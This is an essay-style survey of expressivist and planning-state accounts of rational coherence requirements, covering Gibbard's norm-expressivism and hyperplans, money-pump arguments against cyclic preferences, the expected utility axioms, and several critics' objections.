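# Expressivist and planning-state accounts of rational coherence requirements

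## What is a coherence requirement, and what would it be to explain one without normative facts?

A coherence requirement is a demand that an agent's attitudes (mostly beliefs, intentions and preferences) fit together, whatever they are about. *Structural Rationality and the Property of Coherence* (Daoust 2022) gives the example of Linda, who believes that she is a bank teller and also believes that she is not. An observer can tell that something has gone wrong in Linda's thinking without knowing where she works. Philosophers now tend to call the subject "structural rationality", a term that Kiesewetter and Worsnip's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Structural Rationality* (2023), traces to 2007 work by T. M. Scanlon.

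Nearly everyone agrees that Linda is irrational, but philosophers disagree about what calling her irrational means. It may state a normative fact, a fact about what she ought to believe or has reason to believe. Expressivists deny this. They hold that normative sentences get their meaning from the states of mind they express. Allan Gibbard, who has developed the view furthest, first identified those states with accepting norms and later with planning. If Gibbard is right, incoherence is a conflict among such states and can be explained without normative facts.

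### Three requirements

Suppose a man intends to spend all of Saturday in Lisbon and also intends to spend all of it in Oslo, while believing that he cannot do both. Each intention might be sensible on its own, but together they violate a requirement not to intend things one believes incompatible. The scope of this requirement is less clear than this case suggests. Daoust describes a tourist, Michelle, who can afford to visit only nineteen cathedrals but plans to visit twenty, because she expects at least one to be closed for repairs. She intends to visit each cathedral while knowing that she will not visit all twenty, yet it is hard to call her confused. Some philosophers respond that intentions come in degrees, as confidence does.

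Another requirement links ends to means. Suppose someone intends to shop for groceries today and believes that to do so she must get on her bike now, but does not intend to get on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person is incoherent in this way if, at the same time, she intends an end E, believes that she will achieve E only if she now intends to do M, and does not intend to do M. This wording excludes cases that involve no incoherence. A traveller who intends to reach Alaska and knows that she could fly may decline to fly, because she can go by sea. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth and knows that it will hurt need not intend the pain, since the tooth will come out whether or not she does. A new doctoral student need not yet intend to submit the paperwork that will one day complete her degree. Because so many cases are excluded,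 real opportunities for means-end incoherence may be rare, as Joseph Raz has noted.

Preferences can also run in a circle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, shows how a reasonable person might come to have such preferences. She cannot taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, and when she tastes no difference she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Each preference has a decent explanation, but the circle still looks like a defect.

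In all these cases, the complaint is about the combination of attitudes. Kiesewetter and Worsnip illustrate this with Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal will want him to give up the first belief, an anarcho-capitalist will want him to give up the second, and someone without political views may have no advice, but they can all agree that he is incoherent.

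Philosophers have no accepted account of what incoherent combinations of attitudes have in common. Daoust counts at least 25 supposed requirements in the literature, from traditions as far apart as Aristotelian ethics and probability theory, and finds no property that unites them. An expressivist might hope to supply one. Several philosophers, including Gibbard, have explored the idea that attitudes are incoherent when they cannot all succeed. Kiesewetter and Worsnip object that this fits degrees of confidence badly, since a confidence of 0.6 does not succeed or fail in any obvious sense.

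### Fitting together and having reason

A person's attitudes can fit together even when there is no reason to hold them, and there can be reason to hold attitudes that don't fit together.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war. He intends to start one, and he knows that pressing a certain button is necessary and sufficient. If he then intends to press the button, his attitudes cohere. Anyone who thinks that reasons depend on what is valuable, regardless of what the madman wants, will deny that he ought to press it. Philosophers who tie reasons to desires may disagree, but many of them find coherence without supporting reasons in other cases. Suppose someone wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Her intention to mix the contents with tonic coheres with her other attitudes,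 but nothing about her actual circumstances counts in favour of drinking it.

A person can also be incoherent when no single attitude of hers goes against her reasons. Suppose a woman's reasons permit but do not require a trip to the supermarket, and she rightly believes she must take the bike to get there. Her reasons allow her to intend the trip, and they allow her not to intend to take the bike, but combining the two is incoherent. This case is a problem for philosophers who want to reduce coherence to responding correctly to reasons. Kiesewetter has replied that a person who keeps an intention she will not carry out is liable to waste resources, so she does go against a reason. Perhaps she usually does, but the original complaint was that her attitudes do not fit together, and that complaint seems to hold even if she wastes nothing.

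The difference between coherence and reasons also affects how to word a requirement. Take a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On a "narrow-scope" reading, he is required to intend the killing because he has this end and this belief. If "required" implies "ought", he ought to intend a murder merely because of that end and belief. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most find it unacceptable. On a "wide-scope" reading, the requirement applies to the whole combination, so he can satisfy it by intending the killing, giving up the end, or revising the belief. Defenders of the narrow reading object that these options are not equally rational, since it is odd to abandon a belief simply because one lacks the attitude that it calls for. The idea of a clash among plans fits the wide reading better, because a clash does not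 settle which plan to give up.

### The pizza money pump

One argument against cyclic preferences seems to need no theory of reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, gives it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an article for the online reference site Arbital. In his example, a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza when he starts getting offers to swap it.

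| Offer | Why he accepts | Slice he now has | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | mushroom | 0 |
| pineapple for mushroom, at a price of one cent | prefers pineapple to mushroom | pineapple | −1 cent |
| onion for pineapple, free | prefers onion to pineapple | onion | −1 cent |
| mushroom for onion, free | prefers mushroom to onion | mushroom | −1 cent |

The diner ends with the slice he started with and one cent less than if he had refused every offer. Decision theorists call his strategy dominated because it does strictly worse than some alternative open to him. A series of trades like this is called a money pump because an exploiter can keep repeating it.

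The loss doesn't have to be money. In a note to Arbital's copy of the article, Yudkowsky adds that the cent can stand for the time the diner wastes moving slices around, which nobody else gains. In Steve Omohundro's version, a traveller who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose spends a lot of time taking taxis between them. The argument also doesn't settle which topping is best, because a diner with any of the six possible rankings of three toppings without ties would keep his cent.

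Gustafsson accepts the obvious reply that a diner who saw the offers coming would not fall for them. Suppose the diner knows all three offers in advance and knows that the trading stops once he refuses. He can reason backwards. If he held onion, he would swap it for mushroom, so accepting onion means ending up with mushroom. He prefers pineapple to mushroom, so he pays his cent for pineapple and then refuses onion.

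But Gustafsson also redesigns the pump so that foresight leads the agent to pay. In pizza terms, the diner starts with mushroom and can pay a cent to keep it and hear no more offers. If he declines, he can take onion. If he declines again, he can take pineapple or keep mushroom for free. At that last stage he would take pineapple. Knowing this, he would take onion at the stage before, since he prefers onion to pineapple. So his initial choice is in effect between onion and mushroom less a cent, and he pays if having mushroom instead of onion is worth a cent to him. He could have kept the mushroom for free by refusing every offer. Each choice is reasonable given his preferences, so Gustafsson locates the fault in the structure of the preferences and not in the choices.

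Kiesewetter and Worsnip cite several philosophers who think the loss only reveals that the preferences are irrational, rather than making them so. Their reasons are that the loss is hypothetical, that it will almost certainly never happen, and that only someone who knew the diner's preferences could inflict it. All sides can accept that these trades, made in this order, cost the diner a cent, but it is a further claim that the diner's preferences are therefore at fault.

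### The axioms of expected utility

Preferences that run in a circle violate transitivity, one of four axioms behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Steele and Stefánsson set the axioms out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). They concern preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield various prizes with known chances. In plain words:

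- Completeness: of any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does when each comes mixed with the same chance of the same third thing.

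In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when one can assign utilities to the outcomes so that she always ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. Suppose she ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam as holidays, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. The theorem is purely mathematical, and an "ought" enters only when someone adds that a rational agent must satisfy the axioms.

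That addition is more tempting for some axioms than for others. Many philosophers reject completeness as a requirement because they think rationality constrains the judgments a person has but does not oblige her to have a judgment about everything. A case that Maurice Allais devised in 1953 challenges independence. In the version that Steele and Stefánsson give, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so independence rules out this pair of preferences. Many people stand by both preferences on reflection. Gustafsson nevertheless thinks there are compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity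 and independence, and something that falls just short of one for continuity.

### Three readings of one sentence

Someone now tells the diner, "You ought not to have those preferences."

A realist takes the sentence to describe a fact that holds whatever the diner or anybody else thinks about it. Joyce illustrates this kind of objectivity in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*: whether a diamond is made of carbon does not depend on anyone's opinion, but whether it is worth $1,000 does. Joyce is writing about morality, but the definition also applies to what a person rationally ought to prefer. Realism does not guarantee that the sentence is true. A philosopher can believe firmly in reasons and still doubt, as Niko Kolodny does, that there is always a reason to be coherent.

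An error theorist agrees with the realist about what the sentence means but denies that anything in the world makes it true. Joyce compares the error theorist to an atheist, who grants that "God exists" purports to state a fact but thinks it doesn't state one. The first error theories were about morality, but Streumer's *Unbelievable Errors* (2017) defends one about all normative judgments, including judgments about reasons for action and about taking the means to one's ends. This kind of error theorist is not telling the diner that the preferences are permissible, since "you may have those preferences" is also a normative judgment.

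An expressivist agrees with the error theorist that there are no normative facts of the realist's sort, but thinks that both the realist and the error theorist have misunderstood what the speaker is doing. The speaker is expressing a state of mind other than a belief about such facts. Expressing a state differs from reporting it. In a comparison from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, one can express dislike of a play by saying that one dislikes it or by booing, and the expressivist's model is closer to the boo. Many recent expressivists also accept that the speaker's sentence is true, provided that "true" marks no substantial property. Calling the sentence true then does little more than assert it again.

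### The puzzle

An expressivist who wants to explain coherence requirements without normative facts must explain both the state of mind of the person who calls the diner irrational and what is wrong with the diner. The second explanation may draw only on ordinary facts about what the diner prefers and intends, what those states dispose him to do, and whether he could act on all of them. The fact that two intentions cannot both be carried out does not by itself explain irrationality. The man bound for Lisbon and Oslo cannot carry out both of his intentions, but two runners who each intend to win the same race cannot both succeed either, and neither runner is irrational. The expressivist has to explain why conflict between one person's attitudes is a fault when conflict between two people's attitudes is not, without assuming that a person's attitudes ought to be free of conflict.

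Error theory makes this explanation more important. If calling the diner's preferences a fault asserts a normative fact, an error theorist must reply that the assertion is false. The diner has still lost the cent, and the theorem still holds. But any argument from the lost cent that relies on such preferences being at fault then has a false premise. Yudkowsky offers the pump partly as a reason to expect sufficiently advanced AI systems to act as if they had consistent utilities. If that expectation depends on incoherence being a fault, it seems to lose this support.

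## How did Gibbard explain judgments of rationality as states of mind?

Gibbard gave his first full answer in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). Instead of defining rationality, he explains what state of mind someone is in when she judges an act, a belief or a feeling to be rational. On his account, she accepts norms that permit it, and she expresses that acceptance when she calls it rational. Someone who calls the diner's circular preferences irrational therefore expresses her acceptance of norms that forbid them, so the account is about her and only indirectly about the diner.

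The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view norm-expressivism and distinguishes it from emotivism, on which moral sentences express or arouse attitudes towards particular things, and prescriptivism, on which they are a kind of command. Gibbard's norms are imperatives of a sort, but they apply to beliefs and feelings as well as acts, and they can permit as well as forbid.

Gibbard uses "rational" roughly as people use "makes sense", which usually expresses permission. But Sinnott-Armstrong (1993) points out in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism* that Gibbard sometimes treats "rational" as a recommendation, and that a norm can permit skydiving without recommending it. Gibbard distinguished the two more carefully in later work.

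### Accepting a norm

Gibbard identifies norm acceptance by its effects, as whatever psychological state, if there is one, leads a person both to avow a norm and to act under its influence. He can't define it simply as the belief that the norm is correct, because he would then be explaining one normative judgment by another.

People avow norms in what Gibbard calls normative discussion, where they work out together what to do, think or feel in a situation they are not currently in. Accepting a norm partly means being ready to avow it in such discussion, when people speak without censoring themselves and expect one another to be consistent. Gibbard calls the influence of this discussion on later conduct "normative governance". Sinnott-Armstrong illustrates it with people who discuss famine relief, conclude that they ought to contribute, and for that reason contribute when the next famine comes.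 A woman who smokes for pleasure or out of habit does not show normative governance, and she need not accept any norm that permits smoking.

A person can accept a norm and still act against it. Gibbard discusses Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give someone what they took to be painful electric shocks, and many complied. In Gibbard's view, such a person may accept norms that forbid cooperating, and think it makes no sense to cooperate, but still cooperate.

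Gibbard (2006), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, offers what he calls speculation about why any species would have such a state. Natural selection favours organisms that keep track of the world, but knowledge helps only a creature with suitable aims. Knowing where a lion is doesn't help an animal that then tries to pet it. Human aims depend heavily on social emotions like resentment and guilt, which push people towards particular actions, such as punishing. Because humans also have language, they can discuss whether an emotion is called for. Gibbard imagines feeling a flash of resentment when someone takes the piece of cake he was hoping for. He may reason that the other person had as much right to it as he did, and the resentment may subside. If it doesn't and he complains, the others may correct him. Someone whose resentment never responded to such talk might harm himself in the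 long run, so selection would favour people whose feelings do respond.

This story explains why people would accept norms without implying that any of the norms are correct. It doesn't show that the word "rational" expresses the acceptance of norms, which is a separate claim about meaning.

Gibbard also had to allow for people who call something rational without having a whole system of norms in mind. In his revised analysis, someone who judges it rational to carry an umbrella rules out certain combinations of a complete system of norms with a complete description of the facts, namely those in which the norms forbid carrying it. She need not have settled on any one system. (In 2003 Gibbard put complete plans, which he calls hyperplans, in place of the systems of norms.)

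Sinnott-Armstrong doubts that normative judgment always brings motivation with it. Suppose a man concludes, after discussing tax evasion, that he is morally required to report his betting income. If he is sure that he won't be caught or feel guilty, he may have no motivation to report it. If accepting a norm requires being governed by it, Gibbard has to deny that this man accepts the norm. If readiness to avow the norm is enough, then students who defend extreme libertarianism only to see whether they can do it consistently would count as accepting it. A realist could also agree that people tend to voice their normative beliefs, so Gibbard's theory would no longer be distinctively expressivist. One could say that accepting a norm normally leads people to be governed by it and to avow it, but that they can still accept it when something blocks these effects. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that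 this makes norm acceptance hard to distinguish from an ordinary belief that usually has the same effects.

He also asks which norms are at issue. Someone who says it isn't impolite to smoke when alone expresses acceptance of norms that permit it, but she hasn't called it rational. If Gibbard specifies norms of rationality, the analysis is circular. If he means all of a person's norms together, the analysis gives the wrong result for someone who thinks stealing a car would be rational but wrong, since that person's norms together forbid the theft. Gibbard's description of "rational" as "a flavorless recommendation on balance" doesn't distinguish this recommendation from others.

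### From norms to plans

In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard turned to a more familiar state of mind. He stipulates that to conclude that fleeing the building is "the thing to do" is to decide to flee, and he suggests that the ordinary word "ought" works in much the same way. This seems to help with the car thief, because he still has to settle whether to take the car, whatever his various norms permit, and "the thing to do" expresses what he decides.

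Schroeter and Schroeter (2005), in *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, note that the new theory continues the old one, since Gibbard suggests that people build systems of norms out of simple plans. They also explain why plans suit his purpose better than desires. A man can have mixed feelings about courting a woman without any obvious fault, but it is hard to imagine him planning both to court her and not to court her.

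Many judgments of rationality are about other people, and nobody can literally decide for someone else. Yalcin (2022), in *Modeling with Hyperplans*, gives the example of Holmes thinking that packing is the thing for Watson to do. On Gibbard's account, Holmes plans to pack in the hypothetical case of being in Watson's position, with Watson's evidence. Gibbard (2009), in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, says that we have good grounds for believing in natural selection but that David Hume, who died in 1776, did not. In saying so, he expresses a plan to believe in natural selection given our evidence and not to believe in it given Hume's. Similarly, someone who calls the pizza diner irrational plans not to have circular preferences in the case of being the diner.

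Gibbard uses "plan" in a stretched sense here, because people don't choose their beliefs, feelings or preferences as they choose their actions. In the lectures he admits that talk of planning feelings sounds artificial. He defends it by arguing that when someone judges resentment to be unwarranted, the judgment affects the resentment somewhat as a plan affects action.

Morton (2014), in *Skookumchuck, Kiidk'yaas, Gibbard*, argues that planning for other people leads to a dilemma. Suppose a modern reader judges that Julius Caesar ought not to have crossed the Rubicon. To plan as Caesar, she would need his attitudes to honour and to his family name, and his knowledge of hundreds of people whose names are now lost. She might make a rough plan with what she knows, but she may then miss that holding back would have been a disaster by Caesar's own standards. Or she might be saying what a perfectly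 informed planner would decide, but then she is asserting a fact, not planning. Gibbard could perhaps accept that such plans are rough. People also plan for themselves with limited information, and when they learn more, they call the old plan a mistake and plan differently for the same circumstance. A historian who learns more about Caesar can do the same.

Schroeter and Schroeter also object that people often judge that they should do something but don't plan to do it. Most philosophers consider such weakness of will common. In 2003 Gibbard held that if someone thinks she ought to defy a bully right now, and can, but doesn't, then part of her mind doesn't really think she ought to. By 2009 he claimed only that a person who thinks an act warranted has a strong tendency to do it, and that it is contradictory to believe an act unwarranted and decide to do it anyway.

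### "Okay" and "ought"

A person can also decide to do something without judging that they ought to do it. Yalcin gives the example of walking to a couch and choosing to step off with his left foot. He doesn't think he ought to use the left, since the right would have done just as well.

In the lectures Gibbard deals with such ties by dividing decisions into two stages. A person first forms preferences, which he also calls valences. If several options tie for first place, she then picks one because she has to do something. Normative judgment belongs entirely to the first stage. To believe that an act is okay is to rule out preferring any alternative to it. Gibbard can then define "ought" in terms of "okay": a person ought to do something when it is okay to do it and not okay not to do it.

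In an old story, a donkey starves between two equally good bales of hay. A more sensible donkey, if it could make such judgments, would rule out preferring anything to either bale. It would think that eating either one was okay, so it would not think that it ought to eat the left one. But it would prefer eating to starving, so it would think that it ought to eat one bale or the other, and it would then pick one.

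This refinement invites an objection, which Gibbard raises himself. He began by explaining beliefs about what one ought to do as plans, but a plan to do one thing can't explain the belief that two things are equally okay. So it seems we need to understand "okay" first. Perhaps being okay is a property we can know some acts to have. We could then define "ought" in terms of "okay" and explain plans in terms of "ought", since deciding how to live would just be forming a belief about what one ought to do. Gibbard would then have explained things in the wrong order, and realism would be right.

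Gibbard replies that preferences, and restrictions on preferences, come before both the plan and the belief, and that he can explain "okay" and "ought" in terms of them. He does this by saying what believing an act okay consists in, not by offering a synonym for either word. He adds that anyone who starts with the belief has to explain what "ought" and "okay" mean, and that if the explanation appeals to strange nonnatural properties, his own order of explanation is better. This argument is a comparison of explanations, not a proof, and it doesn't work against a realist who can say plainly what the words mean.

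One worry is that the explanation is empty. Yalcin points out that "thinking what to do" can mean deciding on an action or thinking what ought to be done, and explaining "ought" by the second would be circular. In his *Reply to Commentators* (2022), Gibbard says that perhaps he should drop the word "plan" and speak of what people permit, require and forbid themselves to do. He restates the worry as the thought that permitting oneself an act may just be believing it permissible. A. J. Ayer, an early emotivist, explained believing something good as approving of it, and Gibbard compares the worry to the old complaint that approving of something is just believing it good. He answers that Ayer could identify approval by a person's tendency to promote what she approves of. Forbidding oneself an act likewise has a role in how people come to act. Someone who has resolved her uncertainties permits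 herself one or more options, forbids herself the rest, and picks one if she has permitted more than one.

The answer works only if we can recognise that role without first asking what the person believes is permissible. The example of walking to the couch suggests that we sometimes can. Someone who starts with her left foot out of indifference will readily use her right if a chair is in the way, while someone who has forbidden herself to start with her right foot will tend to move the chair.

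### Describing and endorsing at once

Gibbard's 1990 theory holds that normative judgments express special states of mind and that they do not state normative facts. Sinnott-Armstrong observes that one can accept either claim without the other, which makes four positions possible.

| | States a normative fact | States no normative fact |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses a special state of mind | mixed theory | pure expressivism (Gibbard) |
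| Expresses no such state | pure descriptivism | neither expressive nor descriptive |

Gibbard argued that treating "rational" as a description misses the word's chief point, which is endorsement. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that this is an objection only to pure descriptivism, because we can use a word to describe and endorse at once. Someone who calls a bridge unsafe, for example, both describes the bridge and warns people off it. A theorist who thinks "rational" has both uses can also accept Gibbard's account of disagreement, on which people who disagree about what is rational express incompatible states of mind.

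That seems right, so Gibbard needs another reason to leave the description out. He could say that it adds only properties that are hard to believe in. Mixed theorists think it adds something people actually mean. Gibbard himself grants that someone who calls an act rational claims a kind of objectivity, as well as claiming that her own norms permit the act.

Gibbard tries to account for this claim without normative facts by appealing to norms about which norms to accept. Suppose a man accepts a norm against drinking alcohol. If he also accepts a higher-order norm that lets people accept a different norm about drinking, his abstinence is a personal commitment, and he doesn't think that drinkers are irrational. If his higher-order norm requires everyone to accept the norm against drinking, he treats abstinence as a requirement of rationality. Sinnott-Armstrong objects that the man might regard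 this higher-order norm as optional too. Gibbard would then need a further norm that requires people to accept it, and another that requires them to accept that one, with no obvious place to stop. A realist can say that the speaker claims his norm matches a reality that rules out every rival norm at once.

Sinnott-Armstrong stresses that what normative judgments mean is a separate question from whether normative facts exist, so the objection does not show that there are such facts. Someone who accepts a mixed theory but thinks there are no normative facts is an error theorist. She can agree with Gibbard about the state of mind of the diner's critic, but she will add that the critic has also said something untrue.

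### What the theory assumes

Suppose a man concludes that he ought to help a stranger in need, and helps him. According to Gibbard, a full scientific account of the man would include his reaching that conclusion, the feelings involved and the help he gave, but no fact that he was right or wrong and no special faculty for detecting such facts. If the man has an intuition that suffering counts against an act, he confidently weighs suffering against acts on no further ground. The theory also relies on interpreting what goes on in the man's head as a belief or a plan, which Gibbard suggests treating as a separate kind of inquiry, between science and normative questions.

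Gibbard thinks that some natural property constitutes being the thing to do. A planner has to pick out situations by their ordinary features, because she can't plan to treat two situations differently if she can't tell them apart. If she had a plan for every situation, the acts she planned would therefore share some natural property, perhaps a very complicated one. Gibbard thinks that identifying this property is a task for ethics, not for the theory of meaning. Schroeter and Schroeter object with the case of Andy, whose only aim is to clasp hands as much as possible and who uses "zing" to express his plans. Gibbard has to say that "zing" picks out the same property as everyone else's "the thing to do", although nothing in Andy's use of the word points to that property. This is more a problem for Gibbard's claim to agree with realists than for his account of what Andy is thinking.

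Gibbard has also changed his view of whether normative judgments can be true. In 1990 he denied that they state matters of fact, truly or falsely. In his 2022 reply he allows that they can be true in a largely deflationary sense, but he again reserves "factual" for what is not purely normative.

Gibbard's 2009 paper makes it harder to say that the theory relies only on psychological facts. In it he explores the idea that meaning is itself a normative concept, so that to say what a word means is to say how one ought to use it. On this view, his own claim that "ought" expresses plans is also normative, and he acknowledges a kind of circularity. The idea also applies to a person who believes an act is unwarranted but decides to do it anyway. Gibbard says that anyone who calls her state of mind contradictory is making the normative claim that one ought not to combine that belief with that decision.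 For an expressivist, this claim expresses a further plan and needs no normative fact to back it. But because the claim is normative, Gibbard has not described the conflict in her mind in purely psychological terms.

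## What makes a set of plans inconsistent?

Someone who thinks she ought to leave now, and also that it is okay to stay, seems to contradict herself, even if neither judgment describes a fact. Gibbard explains the contradiction by imagining that she makes up her mind about everything. If she can't do that while keeping both judgments, they are inconsistent.

To make up her mind about everything, a planner would have to settle every question of fact and adopt a hyperplan. Yalcin sets out the definition from Gibbard's 2003 book. A circumstance consists of a possible world, a person in it, and a time at which that person has a choice. A hyperplan sorts the options in every circumstance into permitted and forbidden, and always permits at least one. It therefore covers every choice that anyone faces or might have faced.

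A possible world paired with a hyperplan amounts to a complete view of how things are and what to do. Gibbard models the content of a judgment as the set of pairs that fit it. The judgment that it is raining excludes every pair whose world is dry, whatever the hyperplan. A judgment about what to do now depends on both members of the pair, because a hyperplan permits acts only relative to a circumstance, and the world helps determine which circumstance the agent is in. As Yalcin points out, Holmes can't think that packing is the thing to do unless he thinks he is able to pack, and whether he is able to is a factual matter.

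Two definitions follow:

- Judgments are consistent if at least one pair lies in all their sets.
- Judgments commit a person to a further judgment if every pair they share also lies in its set.

### Taking an umbrella

Suppose there is one person, one moment of choice and two possible worlds, one rainy and one dry. In each world she can take an umbrella or leave it. For each world, a hyperplan permits only taking it, only leaving it, or both, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 hyperplans. Pairing each hyperplan with each world gives 9 × 2 = 18 pairs.

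| Judgment | Pairs that fit it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| If it rains I ought to take the umbrella | either world, with a hyperplan that permits only taking it in rain | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| It is raining | the rainy world, with any hyperplan | 9 |
| I ought now to take the umbrella | a world, with a hyperplan that permits only taking it in that world | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| It is okay now to leave the umbrella | a world, with a hyperplan that permits leaving it in that world | 6 + 6 = 12 |

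Three pairs of a world and a hyperplan fit both "if it rains I ought to take the umbrella" and "it is raining". In each, the world is rainy and the hyperplan requires the umbrella in rain. The hyperplans differ only about dry weather. All three pairs also fit "I ought now to take the umbrella", so anyone who accepts the first two judgments is committed to this one. None fits "it is okay now to leave the umbrella", so accepting that as well would be inconsistent.

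In the table, the conditional is a plan for rain, which she can hold on a dry day. A logician might count every pair with a dry world as fitting it too, so that 12 pairs would fit instead of 6. The result would be the same, because "it is raining" excludes the dry worlds.

Nothing in the counting uses the word "ought", but the result depends on what counts as a hyperplan. If a hyperplan could forbid every option, there would be 16 hyperplans and 32 pairs, and 8 of those pairs would forbid both taking the umbrella and leaving it. A person could then consistently forbid herself both. Gibbard's requirement that a hyperplan permit something rules this out. The requirement is sensible, since she will do one or the other, but the model takes it for granted. (Whether the model also handles negation and indifference correctly is a further dispute.)

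### Gibbard's account of what is wrong

The model classifies sets of judgments as consistent or inconsistent, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the inconsistent ones. For beliefs, the easy answer is that at least one must be false. Gibbard agrees that when plans are incoherent, the corresponding "ought" judgments can't all be true. But he doesn't think this is the basic problem, because he wants to explain those judgments as plans before saying anything about their truth.

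His first answer is that nobody can carry out every plan in an incoherent set. Suppose he plans to be both in Berkeley and on top of Mount Kenya today, and he believes that he can't be in both places on the same day. Either this belief is false or he will fail to carry out one of the plans, whatever he chooses.

Gibbard calls this a first approximation, because many of the plans in his theory are for circumstances the planner will never face. Someone may plan what to prefer if she were Brutus on the Ides of March, but she won't carry out that plan even if it is coherent. Other states of mind are constraints on plans. For example, if forced to play Russian roulette, she may plan to pay more to remove two bullets, emptying the pistol, than to remove one. This constraint compares two hypothetical choices, and no single act carries it out.

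So Gibbard answers more generally that a set of plans and constraints is inconsistent if every complete contingency plan conflicts with something in it. When the set also includes beliefs, it is inconsistent if no pair of a complete plan and a complete way the world might be fits everything in it. Gibbard now offers this definition in terms of pairs as an account of what is wrong with an inconsistent set.

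A set of plans can fit into one complete plan even if the plans aren't jointly realisable, meaning that people couldn't carry them all out together. A case that Yalcin uses for another purpose shows this. John's puppy and Niko's kitten have both swallowed poison, and the only antidote left is enough for one animal and costs too much to buy. Jay thinks that John ought to steal it for his puppy and that Niko ought to steal it for his kitten. John and Niko can't both succeed, so Jay would be incoherent if incoherence were just the impossibility of carrying out every plan. But Jay's view seems coherent, and a single hyperplan can require the theft in both John's circumstance and Niko's, since these are different circumstances.

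The more general answer therefore seems better at identifying incoherence, but it is less clear why anyone should mind being incoherent in this sense. The man with plans for Berkeley and Mount Kenya will fail at something he set out to do. A woman whose plans for what to do if she were Brutus fit no complete contingency plan won't fail at anything, since she will never be Brutus and nobody has a complete contingency plan. We therefore need a separate explanation of why she should be consistent.

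Gibbard does add that judgments get their content from what they are consistent and inconsistent with. This suggests that an inconsistent set leaves a person with no definite view about what to do. In the umbrella example, someone who thinks that she ought to take the umbrella now and that it is okay to leave it has excluded all 18 pairs, so no way of settling the matter is compatible with everything she thinks. That is a real defect in her view about what to do, though it is not a harm to her.

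### Could anyone have a complete plan?

Gibbard often describes complete views as states of mind, which he calls hyperstates. Someone in a hyperstate has a belief about every question of fact and a plan for every contingency. Under Gibbard's principle of commitment, a person is committed to a claim if she would accept it in every hyperstate she could reach without changing her mind. She may add beliefs and plans where she had none, but not come to believe anything she now denies.

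Morton, in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*, objects that people can't complete their beliefs just by adding to them. Morton knows he has no opinion about whether the next prime minister of Canada will be a woman. If he adds the belief that the next prime minister will be a woman, he still believes he has no opinion about it, because he may not drop any beliefs. Once he has done the same for every other question on which he knows he is undecided, he has an opinion about everything but still firmly believes that his opinions are incomplete. Morton doubts that someone so wrong about his own mind could function as an agent, and says he doesn't know what would count as a plan for such a being.

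Gibbard could restrict hyperstates to those that a functioning agent could be in. But such an agent would notice that her beliefs were complete. The principle would then commit everyone else to the false belief that their own beliefs are complete.

Morton also considers a repair in which someone who completes her beliefs keeps track of which ones are new, thinking, "I used to have no opinion about this, but now I do." Some hyperstates of this kind are sane, but she has infinitely many beliefs to add, and she may add strange ones. She might judge every act, one by one, in a way that matches some natural property, and also believe that some okay act lacks any such property. No finite number of these beliefs need contradict one another. Similarly, a formally consistent theory of arithmetic can affirm something of 0, of 1, of 2 and so on, and also deny that it holds of every number.

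This matters because Gibbard relies on the principle to show that even people without complete plans are committed to his claim that okay acts share some natural property. Morton replies that someone in a hyperstate may deny the claim, even though we can see from outside that her classification matches such a property. If hyperstates like hers count, the principle may be true, but it doesn't support Gibbard's conclusion.

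The umbrella example survives these objections because it doesn't require anyone to be in a hyperstate. A world in which the next prime minister is a woman and Morton has no opinion about it is ordinary. It looks absurd only when we treat it as a description of all of Morton's beliefs. The example doesn't need complete plans either. A plan that requires taking the umbrella when it rains, but doesn't cover dry weather, already conflicts with the judgment that it is okay to leave the umbrella behind when it rains. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) mentions incomplete versions of Gibbard's pairs, for systems of norms that leave something neither required, permitted, nor prohibited.

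Gibbard has since accepted states of mind much like the ones that trouble Morton. In his 2022 reply to Yalcin, he discusses an objection from Robert Stalnaker, who models beliefs as sets of possible worlds. The sentence "Although I don't believe that grass is green, it is" describes a possible situation. A theory that starts from states of mind must represent this situation as the state of someone who believes that grass is green but believes that she doesn't believe it. Gibbard allows such states but thinks it can still be useful to start from states of mind.

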